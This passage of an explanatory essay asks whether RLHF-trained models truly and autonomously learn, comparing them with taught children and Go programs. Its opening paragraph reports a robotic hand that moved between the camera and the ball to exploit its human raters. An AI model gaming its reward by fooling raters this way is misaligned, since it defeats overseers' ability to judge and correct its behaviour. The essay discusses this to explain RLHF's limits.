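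When RLHF goes wrong, it can resemble the Go program's learning. The robotic hand that moved between the camera and the ball had found a weakness in its raters, much as the Go program finds weaknesses in its opponents. Nobody had taught it this trick or wanted it to learn one. Exploiting a weakness is good play in Go, but it defeats the purpose of RLHF, so developers try hardest to prevent some of its most independent discoveries.

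### Would a taught child count as a learner?

RLHF needs people, but that doesn't mean the machine didn't really learn, though critics sometimes conclude this. A child learning to read needs a teacher, the alphabet and books that other people wrote, but the child still does the learning. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF as similar to learning from a person with more expertise.

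Researchers who want more autonomous machines also accept that teaching is compatible with learning. Dupoux and colleagues include following a caretaker's instructions among the ways children learn. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. The policy in RLHF has likewise learned by any ordinary standard, since it changes through its own attempts and can then answer requests that no rater saw.

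The comparison with a child is less helpful in showing that the learning was autonomous. Children choose much of what they pay attention to, and they can ignore a lesson, ask for help or try something else. They also have rewards that no teacher gave them, such as curiosity and the pleasure of getting a toy to work. Children do learn to seek their parents' approval, so parents act partly as raters. One objection to saying that parents "train" their children overstates the difference by arguing that evolution supplied the rewards, which makes parents more like the hired Go players. Still, approval is only one of a child's rewards, while in ordinary RLHF a model of raters' approval supplies nearly all of the reward.

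Children did not choose all their goals, either. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that evolution fixed the mechanism that controls when an animal explores and when it acts, and they would build a similar fixed mechanism into their autonomous machine. Requiring an autonomous learner to invent its own goals would therefore exclude children and AlphaZero. A more reasonable requirement is that the learner has some control over what it practises and can find out for itself whether it succeeded.

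OpenAI chose the requests used to train InstructGPT's policy, and the policy's only sign of success was a score based on earlier human choices. It couldn't look up a fact, test a piece of advice or ask a rater what a ranking meant. Some newer models can search the web or run code during training, which gives them more opportunity to check their own work. That opportunity comes from the tools and checks, which a developer could add with or without human preference ratings.

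Children also keep learning after a lesson ends. Dupoux and colleagues write that current AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once they are in use. A chatbot can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but this doesn't change its parameters. A thumbs-down from the user doesn't change them either, though it may affect a later version if the developer decides to train on it.
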